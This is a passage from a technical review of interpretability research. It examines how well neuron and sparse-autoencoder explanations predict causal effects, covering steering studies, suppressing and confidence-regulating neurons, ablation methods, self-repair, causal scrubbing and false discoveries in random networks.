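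A neuron could also match its explanation perfectly and still fail the test. Suppose a neuron is equally active on every year, so that "years" describes it exactly. Its activation is the same for 2000 and 2023, so replacing one activation with the other changes nothing. The neuron would score zero even if it caused the model to answer with a year instead of a place. The groups chosen by activation succeeded, which shows that real neurons vary enough within a concept for the test to work on large groups. But when a single neuron with a clean explanation fails, that is weak evidence that it plays no role.

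The accuracy measure also counts only complete changes of answer. If the logit for "2024" is 6 above the one for "2001", and swapping each of 100 neurons narrows the gap by 0.1, then swapping all of them changes the answer, but swapping any one alone scores zero. No single neuron passed, so none of those tested decides the answer by itself, but they may still contribute to it.

### Interpretable SAEs and SAEs that steer well

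In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues compared whole SAEs instead of individual units. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability as the average detection score of 1,000 of its latents.

To measure how well an SAE steers, they took 100 of those latents and amplified them one at a time while the model responded to ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose how much to amplify each latent and the other five for the final result. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how much it included the latent's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response that is full of the concept but unreadable scores zero.

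Wang and colleagues then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's $\tau$ summarises the result. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that the more interpretable SAE was also the better one for steering in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs (58% to 71%), where chance would give 50%. Interpretability was thus some guide to steering, but always picking the more interpretable SAE would have meant picking the worse one for steering about a third of the time.

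The association varied a good deal with sparsity.

| Active latents per token (approximate) | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row compares only 15 SAEs, so chance would often produce values up to about 0.37 in either direction, and only the first row is clearly different from zero. That row is also the most relevant to the units in this debate. Paulo and colleagues, for example, used SAEs with fewer than 60 active latents per token. But the average over the six rows is 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so some of the overall association may arise because sparsity affects both scores.

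Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with no steering effect were hiding a stronger relationship. To find the effective ones, they measured how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j.$$

The sum runs over the $k$ most probable tokens. Selecting the latents that changed $C_k$ most, in either direction, raised the average steering score from between 0.13 and 0.17, depending on the model, to between 0.29 and 0.40.

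They report that $\tau$ fell to −0.07 after this selection, and they conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. This value doesn't quite support the conclusion, because $\tau$ compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the first's is 200%. If the second is also more interpretable, the pair counts as a disagreement. Interpretability and steering could therefore still be linked among the selected latents even when $\tau$ is near zero.

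### Words that activate a latent and words that it promotes

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave individual latents two scores. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the latent's direction promotes most, found by reading the direction through the unembedding matrix, as VocabProj does. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they strongly amplified the latent while the model read "In my experience," and recorded how much this raised the probability and rank of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens.

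One study scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Most scored high on either input or output and near zero on the other. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and many latents in the layers between scored low on both.

One latent in layer 8 activates strongly on the word "primary" and, according to the unembedding matrix, also promotes it. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it had no recognisable effect at low and medium strengths. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair", but none of its top activating tokens is a form of that word, so its input score is 0. Its output score is 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength made the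 model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

A few latents scored high on both, and these can mislead. One is active on "contact" and most strongly promotes forms of that word, but when Arad and colleagues steered with it, the model kept writing "lenses". Steering with another, for "mission", produced "statement". Someone who knew only what activates the first latent would expect more talk of contact, but its main effect in these texts was to produce a word that often follows "contact".

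The input score measures whether a latent promotes the same tokens that activate it, not how good an explanation is, so these results are weaker evidence against the correlation score than they look. The apostrophe latent, which promotes "s", would get an input score near 0, although its effect is easy to guess from its inputs. Late layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which usually differs from the current one, so low input scores are expected there. The study does show that a list of activating tokens, read literally, is a poor list of promoted tokens for most late latents.

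Output scores helped find latents for steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9, the promoted tokens appeared an average of 1.1 to 1.4 times per generated text, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 times without the filter. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the filter and this measure of success depend on the same 20 tokens.

The AxBench benchmark gives a more independent check. It pairs each of 1,000 latents with a written concept, and a judge rates the steered text on the same three qualities that Wang and colleagues used. In Arad and colleagues' tests, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 (1.9-fold) in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 (1.2-fold) in layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered results with lower scores from an earlier study.

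Rankings based on statistical association have a similar problem. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), researchers steered with the top $k$ latents from several rankings and increased $k$. The results did not keep improving with any of the rankings, apparently because some highly ranked latents had little effect or steered in the wrong direction.

### Full stops and state capitals

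Studies of many units can hide what goes wrong in particular cases. The simplest case is OpenAI's example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Nobody has reported finding such a neuron, so it has no score. A researcher who found one could test which it does by raising its activation in the middle of a sentence. If it signals capitals, the next word should become more likely to start with one. If it counts sentences, the next word should hardly change, but the model might later miscount the sentences in the text when asked. The example doesn't show how often an explanation leaves a unit's function unclear.

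In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues scaled the activation of a neuron described as "'is' when referring to state capitals" and could change the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions. Transluce had used a simulator to choose this description from 20 candidates, but the paper doesn't give the description's score.

Readers cannot infer this role from the description. A neuron active on "is" in such sentences might have promoted the names of states, marked the topic for later layers, or done nothing important. But the description did identify the right subject, so it would have been a good starting point for someone looking for neurons involved in recalling capitals. Arora and colleagues used descriptions this way. They started with 257 neurons that had large estimated effects on the model's answer to the question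 about Dallas, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and the changes fitted the descriptions. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

This is some of the best evidence that descriptions chosen by simulation can help predict effects. However, the researchers had already selected the neurons for their estimated effects, picked the 23 by hand, and chose a separate steering strength for each group. Choosing neurons by description alone, as Huang and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

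### Neurons that suppress what they seem to predict

A more serious error arises when a unit does the opposite of what its inputs suggest. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found many such neurons in GPT-2 models retrained from different random starting points. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes or suppresses. Many neurons in the later layers either raise or lower the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050 or tokens that contain an opening bracket, and have little effect on most other tokens.

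The suppressing neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. If an explainer saw the top passages for a neuron that suppresses years, it would probably write something like "positions just before a year", and a simulator that could predict where years come next would score well with that explanation. Most readers would conclude that the neuron helps to predict years.

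Suppose such a neuron is active where the model would otherwise give a year a probability of 70%, and lowers this to 60%. Elsewhere, years have a probability of 1%. In ordinary text, years are then 60 times as probable where the neuron is active as where it isn't, but removing the neuron would raise their probability back to 70%. The neuron's activation has a strong positive correlation with the probability of a year, while its effect on that probability is negative, as with the latent that lowered the probability of "Turkish".

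Gurnee and colleagues labeled tokens automatically instead of having a language model write and score explanations, so these neurons have no correlation scores. They used several hundred labels, such as whether a token contains a digit, and calculated how much of the variance in a neuron's activation each label explains. They then applied the same labels to the neuron's effects on the vocabulary. Variance explained has no sign, so it can show that a neuron affects years differently from other tokens without showing whether it promotes or suppresses them. To tell the two apart, they used skewness, which is positive when a neuron's few extreme effects are increases and negative when they are decreases.

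These neurons are fairly common. In all five versions of the medium-sized GPT-2, neurons that promote a set of tokens became more frequent past the middle layer, and suppressing neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines several promoting and suppressing neurons for the same set, each with its own errors, to better estimate how likely the next token is to be a year. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the same kinds of neuron in newer models, including some that run a block of layers several times. In most of those looped models, the neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once.

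Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found a related pattern by comparing neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. Some neurons detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it. Others, which they call depletion neurons, detect a direction and remove some of it. For the simple kind of neuron, take input weights of length 1 and output weights $w_{\text{out}} = -c\,w_{\text{in}}$. After the neuron has acted, the amount of its own direction in the residual stream is

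$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot (x + a\,w_{\text{out}}) = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x - c\,a.$$

If the amount along the direction starts at 5, the activation is 5 and $c = 0.5$, only 2.5 remains. If the direction stands for a concept, an accurate description of the neuron's input would name that concept, but the neuron's immediate effect would be to weaken it. Neurons that strengthen what they detect dominate in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion. An input description is therefore a better guide to the sign of a neuron's effect in the early-middle layers than in later ones.

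### Neurons that change only the model's confidence

Some neurons have an important effect without favouring any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with very large weights and almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how such neurons act in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, of which the unembedding matrix almost ignores about 12. Let $n$ be a vector in those dimensions and $s$ the size of the residual stream before rescaling. If a neuron adds $n$, the logits change from

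$$\frac{W_U x}{s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{W_U (x+n)}{s'} \approx \frac{W_U x}{s'},$$

where $s'$ is the new size. The added vector contributes almost nothing to the logits itself, but it makes $s'$ larger than $s$, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the logits changes these to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same and the model is less sure.

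To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation, once with the rescaling factor free to change and once with it frozen. For randomly chosen neurons, freezing the factor did not significantly change the effect on the model's loss. For six of these confidence neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found such neurons in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

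Stolfo and colleagues also studied what happens when a sequence of tokens repeats. The neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the damage when the model is confidently wrong. An input description such as "repeated text" might predict such a neuron's activity quite well, but a reader could easily infer from it that the neuron helps to continue the repetition. VocabProj would not help either, because the neuron hardly affects any token directly. The researchers identified the neurons from their weights and interventions, and did not report explanation scores for them.

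Gurnee and colleagues describe another kind of effect that a list of tokens would not capture. Attention heads often give all their attention to the first token of a text. This in effect switches the head off, because that token contributes very little. A neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium increases a layer 5 head's attention to the first token, so a description of what the neuron does has to name that head.

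### Steering, averages and duplicate units

A latent can have a function in the network without being useful for steering. To compute the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the activation of the strongest latent on the prompt, which may be far outside a latent's normal range. A latent in layer 8 may serve mainly to pass on to later layers the information that the text contains the word "primary", even if amplifying it doesn't change the continuation of "In my experience,". This is a good reason not to treat early latents with low output scores as useless. But a high correlation score still doesn't establish what a latent does, because "active on 'primary'" doesn't specify how later layers use that information.

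The objection is weaker for the suppressing neurons because they act close to the output and at their normal activations. Their effect on the logits is the opposite of what we would expect from their inputs.

Defenders can also point out that averages over SAEs don't show whether latents with better explanations steer better within a single SAE. Suppose one SAE has two latents with detection scores of 0.7 and 0.9 and steering scores of 0.3 and 0.5. Another has two latents with detection scores of 0.8 and 1.0 and steering scores of 0.1 and 0.3. Within each SAE, the latent with the higher detection score also has the higher steering score, but the SAE with the higher average detection score has the lower average steering score. The relationship among the latents of one SAE could therefore be much stronger or much weaker than the 65% agreement that Wang and colleagues found would suggest.

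Direct evidence about single units is mixed. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, and latents such as the one for reputation contributed to it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2024 study of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, which reports that the effect of ablating a latent correlated much more closely with an estimate of its influence on the output than with its activation. However, that comparison did not measure how well the latents had been explained.

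*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the defenders some support. In each of three models, researchers used a probe to find a direction that predicts whether the model will give in and change its answer, and then removed that direction. The probes scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the direction made no difference in the two models with the lower scores, although even the weakest direction was a statistically significant predictor. In the third model, it reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. One would expect this pattern if more accurate predictors are more likely to have a causal role, but three models are too few to establish a threshold.

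Redundancy is another reason to be cautious about negative results. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the logit for "Mary", and the model answers "Mary" as long as together they add at least 2. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time and looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that neither had a role.

Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seem to do the same job, including several for the same word and 105 that respond to the start of a text. Few of these neurons are exact copies. They may average out one another's errors, or share a common use and differ in rarer ones. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model can also hold the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one token what a researcher has removed at another. Other components may also compensate for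 the loss, which is known as self-repair.

Whether a test finds an effect can depend heavily on what it measures. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined latents in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in prompts like the one about John and Mary. When a latent's preferred name was the correct answer, ablating that latent reduced the name's lead over the wrong one by 0.67 logits on average. Ablation had essentially no effect on other prompts. The normal lead is 3.71 logits, so the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly even with fifteen of these latents ablated at once. A test that counted only changed answers, as the swap test does, would have found almost no effect, although each latent affects the name suggested by the inputs it responds to.

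## Whether ablation and steering are a sounder standard

Critics of the correlation score usually prefer evidence from interventions, which show that a particular change had a particular effect on the texts tested. But researchers mostly want to know what a unit does when nobody is changing it, and interventions can mislead them about that. Even the size of the effect depends on which value replaces the unit's own.

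### What to put in place of the activation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several kinds of ablation on GPT-2 Small, using prompts like the one about John and Mary. They ablated whole attention heads and neuron layers, one at a time, and measured how much each ablation changed the model's predictions. The table lists the question each method is used to answer and its typical effect size, as a multiple of the effect under their own method, optimal ablation.

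| Replacement value | Question it answers | Typical effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component contributed nothing? | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Mean | What if it contributed its average on every text? | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Value on a random text (resampling) | What if its activity looked normal but had nothing to do with the text? | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Value on a matched prompt with other names (counterfactual) | What if it lacked only the information that the task needs? | 1.1 | 1 |
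| Best constant (optimal) | How well could the model do if the component carried no information about the text? | 1 | 0.91 |

Zero ablation therefore gives an effect about nine times as large as optimal ablation does for the same component in the same model. The ranking of the components also changes, since the rank correlations are well below 1.

Some of these differences follow from simple arithmetic. If the output responds to a unit with a constant slope $\beta$ and the damage is the square of the change in output, the average damage is

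$$\underbrace{\beta^2\sigma_a^2}_{\text{mean}}, \qquad \underbrace{\beta^2(\sigma_a^2 + \bar a^2)}_{\text{zero}}, \qquad \underbrace{2\beta^2\sigma_a^2}_{\text{resampling}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation. Resampling does twice as much damage as the mean because both the old value and the new one vary. In GPT-2 Small the ratio was about 1.9. But on the same assumptions the mean would also be the best possible constant, whereas in GPT-2 Small it did three times as much damage as the best one.

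To find the best constant, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss is as low as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(m(x, n=a),\, m(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $m(x)$ is the normal prediction, $m(x, n=a)$ is the prediction with the component held at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. Zero and mean ablation also hold the component at a constant, so they can't do less damage than $a^*$. Resampling can't either, because its damage is an average of the damage from many constants.

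*Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) argues for resampling instead. According to the paper, people who say that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour usually mean that it carries no relevant information, not that the model would work just as well with the component deleted. Zero ablation comes closer to testing the second claim. Resampling keeps the component's usual range of activity and breaks only the connection between that activity and the text.

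The best replacement value also depends on the kind of unit. An SAE latent is zero on nearly every token, but zero may be an unusual value for a neuron that is always somewhat active. Mean ablation can instead set a latent to an unusual value. If a latent has activation 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.1, a value it never takes.

### States that no text produces

Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods to "spoofing", in which the replacement output gives later layers false information. For example, an attention head may carry the name "Mary" to the end of the prompt. If a researcher replaces its output with one from a prompt about Anna, the model loses "Mary" from that head but also receives "Anna". If the model then answers "Anna", part of the damage comes from the false information. Other components may still carry "Mary", so the later layers receive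 contradictory signals. They were not trained on that combination, so their response may reveal little about how they normally use the head.

An intervention can also produce exactly the expected result through a mechanism that the model never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate, suppose a layer's activity has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a text has some property and −1 when it doesn't, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second is 0 on every natural text, but changing it would affect the later layers. A researcher finds a direction halfway between the two, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Activity along $v$ tracks the property perfectly, because only the first coordinate varies across natural texts.

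The researcher now takes a text with the property, whose activity is $(1,0)$, and gives it the value along $v$ from a text without the property, whose activity is $(-1,0)$. The value along $v$ changes from $1/\sqrt2$ to $-1/\sqrt2$, so the new activity is

$$(1,0) - \sqrt2\,v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, and the later layers change the answer. The direction has a correlation of 1 with the property, and swapping its value changes the output as predicted, but the later layers don't use it on natural texts. Wu and colleagues contested the original argument in a 2024 reply. Whatever such cases are called, a correlation and a successful swap together don't rule them out.

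Interventions on SAE latents have a further complication, because an SAE never rebuilds a layer's activity perfectly. If researchers replace the real activity with the rebuilt version and then ablate a latent, they measure the ablation and the SAE's errors together. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error and changing only the latent's own contribution:

$$\phi'(x) = \phi(x) + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i,$$

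where $f_i'$ is the new activation. This isolates the effect of the edit, although $\phi'(x)$ may still be a state that no text produces.

They also recommend using replacement values that occur naturally and comparing each edit with others of the same size. They count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence of a latent's role in the mechanism. Stronger evidence requires, among other things, tests of other pathways that could have produced the same effect.

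### Two units that do the same job

Ablation can also make the opposite error and miss a unit that the model uses, as with the two neurons that each promote "Mary". In the simplest case, the output is the larger of two units that are always equal:

$$y = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b.$$

Suppose a network outputs 1 when unit $a$ or unit $b$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both units are 1 on the same half of the texts and 0 on the other half. Setting either unit alone to zero doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1 on the same texts. Setting both to zero makes the output 0 on every text.

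The other tests give different results for $a$. Its correlation with the output is 1. Adding 1 to $a$ raises the output by 1 on every text, so steering shows an effect. Mean ablation, which sets $a$ to 0.5, leaves the output unchanged where $b$ is 1 but raises it from 0 to 0.5 elsewhere. Optimal ablation replaces $a$ with the constant 0, which has no effect. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question, since the model can do just as well without $a$, but it would be wrong to conclude that $a$ plays no part.

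One remedy is to test whether a unit is sufficient as well as necessary. In the example, $a$ alone is enough to produce the right output, although the model doesn't need it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) apply both tests to whole SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. For sufficiency, they replace a component's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and check whether GPT-2 Small can still do the task with the two names. For necessity, they average out the part of the activity that the SAE captures, keep the rest, and check whether performance falls as much as it does under mean ablation.

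Makelov and colleagues also tested whether editing a few latents could change which name the model treats as the recipient. For comparison, they built directions from labels for the names and their order in the prompt. The SAEs had latents that were easy to interpret in terms of the task, but editing them controlled the model less well than editing the labelled directions. One problem was that SAEs sometimes split a two-way distinction, such as which name comes first, into many latents. Ablating one of these latents might have little effect even if the distinction as a whole is essential.

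Ablating groups of units would reveal such cases, but there are far too many to test them all. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a model may spread a job over more than two neurons.

### Self-repair that precedes the damage

In the example, $b$ behaves the same way whether or not $a$ is present. In reports of self-repair, however, other components change what they contribute after an ablation. Self-repair would be a serious problem for ablation if models had backup parts that switched on only when something else failed.

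Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of what looks like repair after ablation is something the components were already doing. They had four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect.

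The researchers then varied the core's activation gradually. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Any replacement value $v$ has a "dose"

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its normal value, 0 when it is at the midpoint and doesn't distinguish the two statements, and −1 when it has the partner's value.

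This scale shows why zero ablation can be misleading. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of $2 \times 4/(-4) = -2$. This pushes the activation past its value on the false statement instead of just removing the neuron's evidence about truth. On the false statement, the dose is +2, which strengthens the correct signal.

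Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the sample has as many true statements as false ones, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1 on single pairs. Resampling from other statements in a balanced set gives a dose near 1 about half the time, which leaves the signal almost unchanged, and near −1 otherwise, which reverses it.

To see how other parts of the model respond, Ahmad and colleagues took directions in later layers and measured each one's contribution $E_r$ at several doses. The contribution is the amount by which the margin falls when the direction gets its value from the partner statement. For most directions, it followed a straight line:

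$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these were "relays", which pass on the core's signal. The other 52 were "counterweights" with negative slopes, which oppose the core in the normal model but do so less as its signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

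A counterweight can make a model seem to repair itself after an ablation, although no component has switched on. Say the core contributes 4 to the margin, and a counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes −1. At a dose of 0 both contributions vanish, so the margin falls by 3. This is the net effect of the core's signal, while its direct effect is 4. Someone who expected the margin to fall by 4 would wrongly conclude that the model had repaired a quarter of the damage.

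The evidence for the straight line is fairly good. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. That result would be hard to reconcile with backup parts that stay idle until the core's signal falls below some threshold, though other smooth curves would fit about as well as a line. The directions whose input weights match the core's output most closely also tended to have the steepest slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But we can't determine the sign of the slope from the weights, so we need an intervention to tell a counterweight from a relay.

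On the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The rest of the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. The researchers also chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold more widely. They don't rule out that other models or tasks involve true backups, which would have a slope near zero in the normal model and become active only after an ablation.

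They chose directions that all have a clear link to truth or falsity in the vocabulary, which is the evidence VocabProj uses for output descriptions. Yet many of these directions had no effect on the verdict in the normal model or worked against it.

### Testing a whole hypothesis with causal scrubbing

Most ablations test one component at a time, but an explanation of a model usually involves several components and a claim about how they fit together. Causal scrubbing tests the whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and specifies which component carries out each step. The method then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right, and measures how much worse the model performs.

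Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers and has to output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents the same for the second, and D represents whether at least one of them is. The third number and a fourth component, C, are supposed to be irrelevant.

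The procedure begins with an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. For this input D represents "yes". The hypothesis implies that D's activation could equally well come from any other input with the answer "yes", so the algorithm picks one at random, perhaps (8, 0, 4). In (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 and the second isn't. A's activation can therefore come from any input whose first number is greater than 3, and B's from any input whose second number is 3 or less. The algorithm also randomly replaces the second and third numbers within A, because A doesn't use them under the hypothesis. C's activation can come from any input. The model computes its output from these mixed activations, and the researcher compares the output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

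After many repetitions, the result is the percentage of performance recovered. It is 100% if the scrubbed model's average loss is the same as the original model's, and 0% if that loss is as high as when the correct answers are shuffled.

Redwood Research tested a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. Hypotheses about parts of the mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the combined hypothesis recovered 72%. The 72% is misleadingly high, because the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 of a model that ignored the brackets and always gave the overall frequency of balanced sequences. In a second model, the standard account of "induction heads", which continue repeated sequences, recovered only 35%. It recovered 86% after the researchers allowed for several extra pathways. A less strict test might not have shown that the first version was incomplete.

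Causal scrubbing also ranks wrong hypotheses sensibly in simple cases. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports a test on a program that adds four digits in a known order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, shuffled answers had a loss of 68.2, and hypotheses with the wrong order of addition had higher losses the more steps they got wrong.

But a false hypothesis can pass if its errors cancel out. In another example from the same work, a program adds a list of numbers and always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random.

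| Real last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| Either | Unchanged | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets 100%. Comparing the errors case by case would have shown that it was false. Such cancellation is more likely when the original model makes many mistakes, because random changes can improve more of its answers.

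Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis when two properties always occur together in the data, because it gives the same result whichever one a component is supposed to represent. Nor can it distinguish two ways of computing the same thing when the hypothesis treats the computation as a single step. But it can be too strict about quantities that vary continuously, because it only swaps activations between inputs that match exactly, even if the researcher would accept a close match.

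These limits matter for explanations of single units. To test the hypothesis that OpenAI's full-stop neuron represents full stops, causal scrubbing would only swap the neuron's activation at one full stop for its activation at another. The hypothesis would therefore pass whichever of the two possible functions the neuron had. The test covers the neuron's effect only if the hypothesis includes the later steps in the computation.

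Few people have built on causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later commented that the method is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. He now thinks researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by whether they help with practical tasks.

### Opposite effects behind an average

Cancellation can also occur outside causal scrubbing, because researchers nearly always average an intervention's effect over many prompts. If steering raises the log-probability of an answer by 3 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%, the average effect is an increase of 1. A description based on that average would get the direction of the effect wrong on that 40%.

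*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, gives two real cases. In the first, an SAE latent seemed important for the task with two names, but it was involved only when the names came in one particular order. In the second, researchers steered a model on questions about gun rights. The average effect rose smoothly with steering strength, but steering worked in the wrong direction for a significant fraction of the questions. The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its mean.

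In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variance in GPT-2 Small. They intervened on each connection between components and recorded the effect separately for every prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. If the effects were normally distributed, about 2% of prompts would then have an effect opposite in sign to the mean, so the average would be a fair guide for most prompts. When they estimated the effects from gradients instead of intervening, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Under the same assumption, more than 16% of prompts would then have an effect of the opposite sign.

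The variation affects which parts of a model researchers identify as important. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard used gradient methods to select the connections that matter for a task, then repeated the selection on random resamples of the same data. On average across three models and three tasks, two selections shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a result stable only if this overlap is above 80% over at least 100 resamples.

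Variance alone doesn't show which prompts differ or why. If a latent matters for only one order of names, its effect is consistent within each order, and separating the two groups of prompts would reveal a simple rule. But trying many divisions until one looks tidy makes false discoveries more likely, so a researcher who finds a promising division should check it on new prompts.

### Causal explanations of random networks

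In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Some spots matched by chance because the researchers had tested a very large number of them without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that it extends to causal methods. One of their examples is the high scores that Heap and colleagues found for random transformers. They also cite work by Sutter and colleagues on causal abstraction, a family of methods that look for a match between the steps of an algorithm and parts of a network, such that changing a step has the same result as changing the corresponding part. Sutter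 and colleagues proved that, in general, existing methods can find such matches even in random networks. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have also found several incompatible explanations that all pass the usual tests.

Changing a unit in a random network does change the output, and anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same number. The error enters when someone uses that number to explain how the network works. When several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, as in the example with two equal units, different explanations can fit the same measurements. The more explanations a method allows, the more likely it is that one will fit by accident.

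The remedy that Méloux and colleagues propose is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights. Let $T$ measure how well an explanation fits the trained network, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the results for $B$ random ones. The estimated probability of doing this well by chance is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

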